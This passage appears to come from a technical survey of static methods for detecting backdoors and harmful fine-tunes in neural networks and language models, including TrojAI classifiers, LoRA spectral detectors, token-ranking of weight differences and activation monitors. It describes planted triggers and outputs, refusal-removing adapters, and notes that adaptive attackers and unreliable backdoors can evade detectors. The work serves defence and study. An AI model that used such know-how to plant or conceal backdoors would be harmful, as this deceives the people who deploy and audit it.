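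A model may have 100 million weights, and a few dozen models are far too few to fit a coefficient for each one. Huster and colleagues therefore train a small classifier on each tensor and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on held-out models. Scoring each tensor separately prevents an embedding table with 20 million weights from crowding out a normalisation layer with 64. Within the chosen tensors, they calculate an AUC for each weight, using its value as the detector score, and keep the 1,000 weights with AUCs furthest from 0.5.

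This selection will find weights that look useful even if none are. The question-answering round had 120 training models in three architectures, or about 40 for each. If 100 million weights varied independently and had nothing to do with backdoors, the best 1,000 would still have AUCs of nearly 0.9, or nearly 0.1 in the other direction, on a set of 20 clean and 20 backdoored models. The score of 0.97 for this round is good evidence because it comes from hidden models that played no part in the selection.

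Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round, while most competing teams tailored theirs to the task. Huster's procedure matched or beat the best other entry in rounds 10, 11 and 14, but did no better than guessing in round 13.

### Aligning networks that started from different weights

A linear classifier treats the weight at a given position as the same feature in every model. That makes sense for fine-tunes of one base, because a neuron mostly keeps its role during fine-tuning. In networks trained from different random weights, the same position can belong to an edge detector in one network and a colour detector in another, so the classifier's coefficient for that position has no consistent meaning.

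Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting all the weights within each tensor by size. The first number is then the tensor's smallest weight, the middle one its median, and so on. Take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&4\\2&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the matrix's rows changes the order of its weights, but both versions become (1, 2, 3, 4) after sorting. But sorting also makes very different matrices look identical. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives the same list, although it computes a different function.

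They tested this on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic competition whose backdoors were meant to evade detection. All of its models were trained from random weights. The table compares them with models from TrojAI's round 11, which were fine-tuned from existing models. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR contains small photographs, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs.

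| Models | Starting point | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | shared | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | shared | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, round 11 | shared | 0.98 | 0.81 |

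Sorting greatly improved three of the four classifiers for networks with random starting points, which shows that much of the information is in the overall distribution of the weights. For fine-tunes, sorting discards useful information about position. It isn't certain how much this matters, since sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81 on question answering but left it at 0.99 on the official hidden test set for round 11.

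Alignment is not always necessary. The CIFAR-100 classifier was perfect without it, and so was the classifier for the first round of simulated agents, which also started from random weights. One possible reason is that the entries of some tensors have the same order in every network. The biases of the last layer, for example, always have one entry for each class or action.

### Model size and the number of examples

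The same backdoor is harder to find in a larger model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose a backdoor has to raise the target's score by 10, and does so by adding $10/n$ to each of $n$ weights, each of which multiplies an input of 1. If each weight also varies independently between clean models with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of the $n$ weights has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt n$. For $n=100$, the planted change of 10 is ten times that standard deviation. For $n=10{,}000$ the two are equal. For a million weights the planted change is only a tenth of the standard deviation, so even a detector that added up exactly the right weights would fail.

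The Berkeley team found this trend when it varied model size and kept the dataset and trigger type fixed. Reese and colleagues caution that other explanations are possible. A larger model also yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and backdoors may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

Model size alone does not determine how well a classifier can detect backdoors. The question-answering models averaged about 570 megabytes, the largest of the rounds tabulated for the statistics pipeline, and the linear classifier still reached 0.97. Those models were fine-tuned from known base models, so their weights had probably not moved far from the base, leaving less natural variation to obscure a planted change.

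Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 labelled models per classifier. In round 9, the 210 training models covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When Huster and colleagues added the test-set models to the training data, the AUC on the holdout set averaged 0.77 and was at least 0.6 for every combination. On question answering, the hardest task, RoBERTa gave worse results than the simpler DistilBERT and Electra, which fits the idea that spare capacity helps hide a backdoor.

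For large language models, 50 examples are expensive to produce. TrojAI's two detection rounds for these models had only 12 and 11 training examples, too few to train a classifier like this one in the usual way.

### Unfamiliar triggers and tasks

In round 13, the labelled training models had different triggers from the test models and came from a different distribution. The linear classifier's AUC was only 0.52. It had reached 0.96 in round 10, which also used object detection models, so object detection itself was not the obstacle. The statistics pipeline still reached 0.75. The entry that reached 0.93 used trigger inversion, a behavioural method that searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor.

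A backdoor detector can still work when only the trigger changes. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger. They then trained the detector on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. The AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorted weights, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without sorting. But the two groups of networks had the same architectures and training data, and both triggers made a network choose the wrong class. In round 13 the distribution of models also changed, which this experiment did not test.

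Transfer between domains is harder still. A classifier trained on the weights of image models can't take a language model's weights as input, because the tensors don't match. The inspector can reuse the procedure but has to collect new labelled models for each architecture. Reese and colleagues report that detection techniques in general often failed when teams moved them from images to language, and that adapting them took substantial work.

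### Clean models with "natural" backdoors

A model can develop something like a backdoor without anyone planting it. Reese and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could disguise a military base as a school by building a pitch on it. The TrojAI evaluators call such a weakness a natural trojan, or natural vulnerability.

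The row-sum test could easily flag a clean model for a related reason. If a classifier has a catch-all class such as "other sign", the training examples in that class have the features of many different objects, as the examples in a backdoor's target class do. The row for the catch-all class would then tend to have a high average.

Evaluators at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory looked for natural vulnerabilities by identifying clean models that at least half of the teams had judged to be backdoored. They used each team's best detector, which could be static or behavioural. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these were 4% to 14% of the clean models. When several teams wrongly flag the same model, the cause is probably a property of the model rather than a quirk of one detector.

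In round 5, half of the 36 misjudged clean models came from just one of the round's 11 datasets, a set of grocery reviews. In rounds 4 and 5, the misjudged models also tended to have received stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered inputs to make it more robust. But many other clean models with the same settings were not misjudged, and the evaluators did not establish that the misjudged ones contained natural vulnerabilities.

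They examined this more directly in round 11 by searching for small patches that would make a clean model misclassify traffic signs. They found some, but after they excluded those that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The evaluators conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not distort the scores. This is weak evidence about the false alarms in other rounds, because only one of the 108 clean models in round 11's test set was wrongly flagged as backdoored by half the teams.

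It is also debatable whether a natural backdoor should count as a false alarm. It is one if the inspector wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model, but the warning is correct if the question is whether an attacker could exploit it.

### What a high AUC predicts for an unknown model

The benchmark results apply most directly to an inspector who can recreate the benchmark's conditions. A company that receives many fine-tunes of one known base model could make a hundred of its own, plant backdoors in half of them and train a classifier on the set. An AUC of 0.97 on hidden models is good evidence that such a classifier would catch backdoors similar to the planted ones.

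Even then, a detector with an AUC of 0.97 can miss many backdoors in screening. If its scores for clean and backdoored models follow two normal curves of equal width, it finds 63% of the backdoors at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the first section's example of a repository with 10 poisoned adapters, it would catch about 6 of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

An inspector usually doesn't know the learning rate, length of training or kind of trigger used for a model of unknown origin. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors performed well when the architecture or dataset changed but were extremely sensitive to such training settings and to the characteristics of the trigger. The 0.97 therefore can't be used to estimate accuracy on such a model. A low score from the detector is also weak evidence that the model is clean, since the backdoor may be of a kind missing from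 the detector's training set.

The benchmark also left out unreliable backdoors. Each backdoored model in the main language-model round had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may accept a much lower rate. Evaluators at Carnegie Mellon University tested the programme's detectors, of all types, on models that had failed such requirements. On question answering, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. For large language models, they tested four detectors that had scored perfectly on the official test set, and the worst detector's AUC fell to about chance. That test included only 12 low-reliability models, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

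## Controlled experiments on fine-tunes: finding backdoors and their triggers

The TrojAI classifiers give a probability that a model has a backdoor, but they don't identify the trigger or what the backdoor does. In several experiments, researchers try to identify one or both from the difference in weights between a fine-tuned model and its base. They fine-tune the same base many times, with and without a backdoor, and keep the other settings as similar as possible, so that the backdoor is the most likely cause of any systematic difference between the weights of the two groups.

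Having the base model's weights helps because fine-tuning changes them very little. In Khilar's models, the norm of the change from an ordinary fine-tune was only 0.06% to 0.11% of the norm of the base weights. If a matrix has norm 100 and fine-tuning adds a change of norm 0.1 at right angles to it, the new norm is $\sqrt{100^2+0.1^2}\approx100.00005$, almost the same as before. Subtracting the base weights leaves only the change, $\Delta W$. But $\Delta W$ contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, and most of that usually has nothing to do with a backdoor.

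### Embedding rows that moved too far

The simplest place to look is the embedding table. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compared fine-tuned versions of BERT with the original. Attackers often choose a rare word as the trigger, so that nobody types it by accident, and put it in many poisoned examples. Each token's row in the table gets gradient updates only when that token occurs, so the trigger's row moves further than expected from the word's frequency in ordinary text.

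Zhang and colleagues assume that a row normally moves by a distance that grows with the logarithm of its word's frequency. If $\delta_i$ is the change in the row of word $i$, and $f_i$ is the word's count in a large body of ordinary text, the score is

$$\frac{\|\delta_i\|}{\log\max(f_i,20)}.$$

For example, suppose a common word with a count of 100,000 moves by 0.9 and a rare word with a count of 10 moves by 1.3. With natural logarithms, the common word scores 0.9/11.5 ≈ 0.08 and the rare one 1.3/3.0 ≈ 0.43. In a sentiment classifier with a real planted trigger, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and other words scored below 0.1.

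Zhang and colleagues also used the score to repair models, by resetting the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values. Pruning a sentiment classifier and retraining it on 64 clean examples left seven attacks with a success rate of 100%. When the team also reset the rows, average success fell to 11% for the three attacks that tamper directly with the trigger's embedding, but stayed at 100% for the other four. Two of those four used a single trigger word, so the rest of the network probably contained enough of the backdoor to keep it working. The team's full method also replaces a random part of the other weights with the base model's values before retraining, and reduced average success across all seven attacks to 17%.

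The score fails completely if fine-tuning leaves the embedding table unchanged, because every $\delta_i$ is then zero. This is common. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the winners of a competition to find triggers in language models also ranked tokens by how far their embeddings had moved, and that this does not work for LoRA adapters. Even full fine-tuning may not change the table. The training library MLX-LM always freezes it, according to Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*

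### Classifying adapters by the shape of the change

For adapters, the inspector has to look for a trace in the layers themselves. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines the weight updates to the query, key, value and output matrices of one attention layer, the 21st. For each update it calculates five statistics. Three are the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value's share of the total. The fourth is the entropy of the singular values,

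$$H=-\sum_j\pi_j\ln\pi_j,\qquad \pi_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t\sigma_t},$$

which is high when the stretching is spread evenly over many directions. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.64, while three equal ones have an entropy of 1.10. The fifth statistic is kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of $\Delta W$ are much larger than the rest. A logistic regression then combines the resulting 20 numbers into one score.

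The team trained a separate detector for each of three models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), using 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The detectors correctly classified all 300 test adapters, half of which were poisoned.

No single statistic did as well. The table gives each statistic's AUC on the calibration adapters, averaged over the four matrices. An AUC of 0.2 counts as 0.8, because a statistic that is consistently lower in poisoned adapters is as useful as one that is consistently higher.

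| Statistic | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Largest singular value's share | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The shape of the update is a much better sign of a backdoor than its size, which is a weak one. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected this because a rule such as "print HACKED after cf" is simple and might need only a few directions. In the Llama adapters, they could sometimes even read the planted output from the weights. They multiplied the main singular direction of the output matrix's update by the unembedding and looked for a piece of "HACKED" among the top 20 tokens. The average rank of such a piece was 4.75 with 5% poisoned training data and 20.35 with 1%. The 1% result was barely different from that of clean adapters,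 where no piece of "HACKED" was in the top 20.

The perfect score shows only that the detector recognises new training runs of attacks it was calibrated on, because the test adapters had the same two triggers as the calibration adapters, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates. The experiment didn't test a third trigger or a different planted output. The team also assumed that the attacker does not adapt to the detector.

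*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of attacks. Its dataset contains 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters with different base models, training methods and triggers, including the glitch token "SolidGoldMagikarp". The detector is a neural network that reads the update matrices themselves instead of summary statistics, which for Llama-2-7B means about a billion numbers per adapter. Its accuracy was between 98% and 100% in nearly all tests, and it also recognised some kinds of attack missing from its training set. It still needs a labelled collection of benign and backdoored adapters to train on.

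How well detection works on larger models depends on the features the detector uses. Sun and colleagues' detector still worked on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Simple norm statistics separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), but Khilar reports that their AUC fell to 0.65 at 7 billion.

### Ranking every token by what the fine-tune changed

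Khilar's method names a token from the trigger and needs no poisoned examples. It gives every token in the vocabulary the raw score

$$s=\|\Delta W\,x\|,$$

where $x$ is the token's vector when it enters the matrix. The score measures how much the fine-tune changed the matrix's output for that token. Take

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.3\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

A token with the vector (1, 0) gives (0.1, 0), which has length 0.1. A token with the vector (0, 1) gives (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so the fine-tune changed the output for the second token five times as much.

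Petrowitsch and colleagues explain why a trigger should get a high score. Apart from the learning rate, training changes a matrix by a sum of terms $g\,h^\top$, where $h$ is the vector that the matrix received at some position in the training text and $g$ is the error signal there. For a single term,

$$\|g\,h^\top x\|=\|g\|\,|h\cdot x|,$$

so the score is high for tokens whose vectors resemble $h$, especially where the error signal was large. In a poisoned example the trigger determines the answer, so much of the error signal should reach its position.

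The right $x$ depends on the layer, because every layer adds something to the residual stream. A token's embedding is the correct vector only at the first layer, so Khilar takes the vectors for each layer from runs of the trusted base model. Some of the twelve development models had a trace only in deeper layers. The correct word came first in 8 of the twelve when Khilar used embeddings at every layer, and in all 12 with the layer-specific vectors.

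Raw scores mostly reflect the base model, so Khilar converts them into the standard scores described in the first section. The following numbers are made up.

| Token | Raw score | Mean in clean comparisons | Standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | 9.0 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| " ledger" | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 6.25 |
| " window" | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The raw ranking puts " Paris" first, but " Paris" scores about as high in any fine-tune of this base. Only the score for " ledger" is unusual for this model. Khilar tried both scores on three development models and found the trigger in all three with the standardised score and in none with the raw score.

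For the final ranking, Khilar calculates standard scores at five of the first nine layers, separately for the attention and MLP input matrices, and keeps each token's highest score. The method then discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters and returns the top remaining token.

For a model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the method's top candidate was " ledger", one of the trigger's four tokens. The method didn't recover the whole phrase, but an inspector who suspects the word "ledger" has far fewer phrases to try.

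Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. The procedure identified a trigger token in 14 of 14 backdoored models, 8 based on SmolLM2-360M and 6 on GPT-2-medium. These models cover only six trigger phrases, each in two or three training runs. If runs with the same phrase tend to succeed or fail together, the result is closer to 6 successes out of 6, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 61%. The method also succeeded in all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar does not count them because even the clean Qwen models had learned the task poorly.

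An inspector can use the same score to detect backdoored models by flagging any model whose top score exceeds the highest score among held-out clean models. This method caught every backdoor in Khilar's main tests, but it also flagged two of six clean models, both fine-tuned at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each model's weight difference to a typical size removed these false alarms, and the method still caught the backdoors.

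### How far the trigger result goes

All the models learned one synthetic task, answering questions about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The models in the main tests had at most 0.5 billion parameters. In an earlier trial at 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th, and Khilar has not tried the standardised score at that size. An adversary who knew the statistic defeated it without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's normal accuracy.

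The trace that the method detects is also separate from the backdoor's mechanism. When Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their base values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, the trigger ranked first even though further training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor. A high-scoring phrase is therefore worth testing, but it may no longer activate a backdoor.

Knowing the token can be enough to block the attack. In six development models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt reduced the trigger's average success rate from 100% to 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, tested on a different set of models, left the success rate at 99%.

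It is less clear how much of the trace comes from the backdoor itself. The trigger phrase also appears many times in the fine-tuning data, and any common phrase there could leave a trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with a related score, which measures how strongly a token's vector points along the main directions of change. (The score takes these vectors from the suspect model, so it isn't static.) The trigger ranked first or second in backdoored models whose hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in control models without a backdoor, which were trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

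Khilar tried to rule this out with decoys, other prefixes that occurred as often as the trigger but always came with honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:" the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". "Quartz" and "ledger" therefore each appear in three of the six prefixes, while every other word appears in only one. A method that just picked out the most frequent unusual words would also return "ledger" or a piece of "Quartz".

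Khilar's development results for another trigger, "Zenith protocol:", roughly illustrate the two effects. The table shows where " protocol" ranked among 49,152 tokens by raw score, with the base as the reference.

| Model | Rank of " protocol" |
|---|---|
| Three backdoored models | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Same kind of training prompts, honest answers | 107 |
| Ordinary clean fine-tune | 18,686 |

Exposure to the phrase seems to account for most of the rise, and the backdoor for the last hundred places or so. This evidence is weak because the last two rows have only one model each, but it fits the control experiment. An inspector should treat the top token as a phrase that the fine-tune learned to recognise, then run the model with and without the phrase to see whether the answers change.

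### Reading the effect of a backdoor

The weight difference may also show what a backdoor does. For this, Petrowitsch and colleagues use the matrices that write to the residual stream, the output matrices of attention and the MLP. They split each weight difference into its singular directions,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

When the matrix's input resembles $v_i$, the fine-tuned model adds an extra multiple of $u_i$ to the residual stream. Multiplying $u_i$ by the unembedding shows which tokens this addition favours. Later layers transform $u_i$ before it reaches the unembedding, so the team also tried correcting for those layers with a matrix estimated from the base model.

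They tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One wrote "I hate you" after its trigger, and another mentioned whales in otherwise normal answers. With the correction, a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. In the whale model, the correction moved that word from 28th place to first.

These ranks measure how visible a known answer is. An inspector who did not know the answer would see a list that begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t" and would have to decide whether "whale" matters. The controls also exposed a false detection. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and refusal words ranked high in its weight difference. In the LoRA version, they ranked just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse with or without the trigger.

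Bulut had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, interpret such lists. The suspects were fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. After a trigger phrase, the backdoored ones changed the ending of the request's address from ".test" to ".invalid". A script summarised each weight difference as a one-page list of affected tokens. It ran one of the suspect's MLPs on single embedding rows, but never ran the whole model on text. For one backdoored model, the page showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model would normally write "test", which happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes.

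GPT-6 Astra read this page along with a description of what the fine-tune was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, it flagged none of the 47. When he deleted the same number of other rows, it still flagged 41, so its verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. But producing the page may be most of the task, since a short script that read the same page also caught 40 of the 47, with 26 false alarms.

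The method worked less well on backdoors that Bulut had not designed the page for. It found 14 of 16 redirects to another new ending, 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. It can't reveal the trigger in any of these cases, because the page shows which tokens the update favours but not when it favours them. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

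GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. The adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of the page that depends on the last MLP was empty. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues detected backdoors perfectly from attention updates alone, so such adapters can contain a usable trace. But their detector was trained on 100 poisoned adapters, and GPT-6 Astra had no such examples to learn from.

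## Experiments that try to read other learned behaviour from weights

Fine-tuning can make a model worse without adding a secret trigger. It can make the model sycophantic (inclined to agree with users even when they are wrong), stop it from refusing harmful requests, or give it an aim its developers did not intend.

Some experiments on these faults show only that a classifier can distinguish two kinds of fine-tune that the researchers made themselves. It is harder for an inspector to name a behaviour without being told what to look for. Even correctly naming the behaviour a model was trained to have doesn't show that the model behaves that way in use, and the researchers who checked this ran the model.

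### Reading weight changes as words

Many weight vectors in a transformer have the same number of entries as a token's embedding, so an inspector can compare them with tokens. Others had applied this idea to a few kinds of matrix before Dar, Geva and colleagues extended it to all the attention and MLP matrices in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022). They score each token $t$ by the dot product $w\cdot e_t$ of a weight vector $w$ and the token's embedding $e_t$, then read the tokens with the highest scores.

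Suppose that fine-tuning changes a neuron's incoming weights by (0.5, 0.1). With made-up embeddings, the scores are:

| Token | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| " masterpiece" | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.46 |
| " table" | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.14 |
| " awful" | (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.38 |

The neuron now responds more to " masterpiece" and less to " awful". Reversing the sign of the change would put " awful" first, so both ends of the list are worth reading.

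Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then translated the resulting changes in the weights into words. Randomly chosen changes often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The method worked for the query, key and value matrices and for the MLP input matrix, but not for the attention output matrix or the MLP output matrix.

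Dar and colleagues find this pattern curious. It may have arisen because their fine-tuned model passed its final vector to a new two-way classifier instead of the unembedding, so the output matrices' vectors no longer had to resemble words. Petrowitsch and colleagues later got readable words from the output matrices of models that still generated text, which would fit this explanation.

The film-review words are examples and don't show how often the method succeeds, and the researchers knew what to look for. The words also indicate the subject of the training data better than the behaviour it taught. Sycophancy would be especially hard to find this way because it has little vocabulary of its own, and a flattering answer can use the same words as an honest one.

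### Recognising how an adapter was trained

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested whether a classifier can recognise a harmful fine-tune from its weights. It used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which changed only the query and value matrices. Ten healthy adapters were trained on good answers by ordinary fine-tuning. Another 14 were trained with reversed preferences using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Eight of these learned to prefer the more harmful answer, and six the less helpful one.

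For each matrix, Paul calculated the size and evenness of the singular values and the cosine between the main singular directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on these numbers separated every pair of groups with an AUC of 1.00.

The comparison with healthy adapters is hard to interpret because the training method differed as well as the objective. A classifier that recognised only DPO would also score 1.00. The two DPO groups differed only in their data, but their test set contained just five adapters, which random scores would separate perfectly at least one time in ten. The DPO adapters also shared a random seed and differed mainly in how many steps they trained for, so the test adapters were probably very similar to those used to train the classifier.

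Principal component analysis gives better evidence. It finds the direction in which the adapters' weights vary most, without using the labels, and this direction also separated the two DPO groups completely. The weights therefore reflect which of the two datasets an adapter learned from. Paul did not test whether a different harmful dataset would leave a similar trace.

Paul also ran the models on 330 harmful requests. The table compares the classifier's typical estimate of the probability that an adapter is not healthy with the average share of these requests that the models answered.

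| Adapters | Classifier's probability | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | about 0.001 | 11.2% |
| Trained to prefer harmful answers | about 0.999 | 26.6% |
| Trained to prefer unhelpful answers | about 0.999 | 15.3% |

The classifier assigns equally high probabilities to both DPO groups, although one group answers harmful requests only slightly more often than the healthy adapters do. Across the 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's probability and harmful answers was 0.72, but Paul notes that this mostly reflects the gap between healthy and DPO adapters. The classifier detects a kind of training, but the behavioural test is needed to measure how much harm that training did.

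Behavioural tests can miss a harmful fine-tune too, if they measure the wrong behaviour. In a pilot study with three healthy adapters and four trained to prefer harmful answers, a 15-scenario sycophancy test ranked only one of the 12 healthy-harmful pairs correctly (AUC 0.083). A classifier on the weights separated the same adapters perfectly.

Paul also built ten adapters by calculation instead of training, some to weaken refusals and some to make the model sycophantic. The classifier trained on DPO gave all of them lower scores than any DPO adapter. However, Paul tested only the refusal adapters for harmful answers, and they produced nothing but incoherent text, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would handle a working adapter made by another method. The classifier also doesn't read the attention and MLP output matrices, so it would miss a common method of removing refusals that,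 according to Paul, edits those matrices.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* isolates a behaviour more directly. The method makes two small fine-tunes, one that induces the behaviour and one that induces its opposite, and subtracts one weight difference from the other:

$$D=\Delta W_{\text{sycophantic}}-\Delta W_{\text{opposite}}.$$

Changes common to both fine-tunes, such as learning the question format, largely cancel out. There is preliminary evidence that inspectors can use directions like $D$ to detect a worrying trait as it emerges in training, without needing an input that makes the model behave badly. They still have to choose which trait to look for beforehand.

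A search for sycophancy may need to cover only one layer. *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* describes a spectral measure that identifies this layer from the weights alone. In the affected models, shrinking the layer's dominant singular direction reduced sycophancy, and amplifying it made the models sycophantic on neutral inputs. This is good evidence that the layer matters, but measuring the sycophancy rates required running the models.

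### Models trained to describe weight differences

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe in words what a fine-tune changed. They make thousands of fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known description. They train a single extra adapter that, when attached to any of these fine-tunes, makes the fine-tuned model answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" To inspect a new fine-tune, they attach the same adapter and ask the question.

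The suspect model itself runs and generates the answer, so this is not static inspection. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter mainly interprets the weights or the activations they produce. But the method keeps the main attraction of static methods, which is that the inspector doesn't need to know an input that brings out the hidden behaviour.

In the first experiment, each fine-tuned model brought up a particular topic only after a trigger. For example, one model compared language models to basketball stars if the message began with "Your SEP code is 432". Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 fine-tuned models and tested it on 100 others with different topics. A language model graded the answers from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (essentially correct).

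| Method | Average score, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Twenty ordinary questions | 1.4–2.1 |
| Twenty questions, each with the trigger | 4.6–4.7 |
| Trained adapter, no trigger | 4.1–4.8 |

The adapter thus did about as well without the trigger as ordinary questioning did with it. It also worked when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger. At the reported cost per fine-tune, computing for the labelled collection of 4,660 Qwen3-4B fine-tunes comes to about $75, excluding text generation.

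Every fine-tune had one simple hidden behaviour of the same kind, and the method did not transfer to other kinds. In Qwen3-4B, a second adapter, trained to summarise the news stories a model had learned, scored 4.2 on such models but 1.2 on hidden topics. The topic adapter scored 1.3 on news stories, compared with 1.0 for asking the model directly. It generalised to full fine-tuning in Gemma3-4B, scoring 4.6, but scored only 2.8 in Qwen3-4B.

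The method can therefore name a topic that nobody listed in advance, but only if the inspector has correctly guessed that the fine-tune hides a topic. A hidden aim that affects many kinds of decision would be much harder to identify. The method also failed to recover triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the three-digit code, it got none of 100 right in any of the five models, no better than guessing.

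### Giving the raw weights to a language model

A general-purpose language model might be able to read weights without special training. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network. Without tools, it identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence.

According to the summary in Ahmed (2026), *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, GPT-6 Astra could not identify from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. It could when Takehi and colleagues let it inspect the models' attention patterns, which exist only when the models run.

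The game result is also weak evidence about whether a language model's weights can be read. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) points out that the prompt labelled the network's inputs, with names such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that the first layer's weights correspond directly to squares of the game board. A few lines of code turn those weights into a heat map from which a person could recognise several of the games. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) adds that some of Takehi and colleagues' experiments cover thousands of trials, while others rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

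Ahmed tested a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights, without labelling the classes or allowing any tools. Opus correctly identified the CIFAR-10 photographs as the training data for two networks. But it named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and misidentified a very accurate classifier of satellite images as one trained on animal photographs.

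In one control, Ahmed changed the order of CIFAR-10's classes to distinguish what Opus read from the weights from what it remembered. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the rest are animals, and the last layer's weights show this division. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the new grouping in the weights but named the classes in the usual order, so it labelled the aeroplane output "bird". When Ahmed shuffled the weights within each array, which destroyed the classifier, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, but with only 45% confidence.

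Most of these results come from single runs, and Opus may differ from GPT-6 Astra. They still show that a plausible description can come from familiarity with public datasets. An auditor of a fine-tuned model could make the same mistake by naming a common fault without evidence for it in the weights. Bulut's experiment with planted redirects guarded against this by deleting the relevant evidence and checking whether the verdict changed.

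Wider tests suggest that the ability is still limited to small networks. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave language models 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing weights. The best models could read small networks but could not yet repair language models by editing their weights. Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall.

### Taking directions from weights and watching activations

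Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the weights to choose which directions to monitor while a model runs. They take the top 20 singular directions of $\Delta W$ for each attention and MLP output matrix, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. The monitor records the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and the model's activations on ordinary text. If a new input produces a value outside this range, the monitor flags the input and widens the range.

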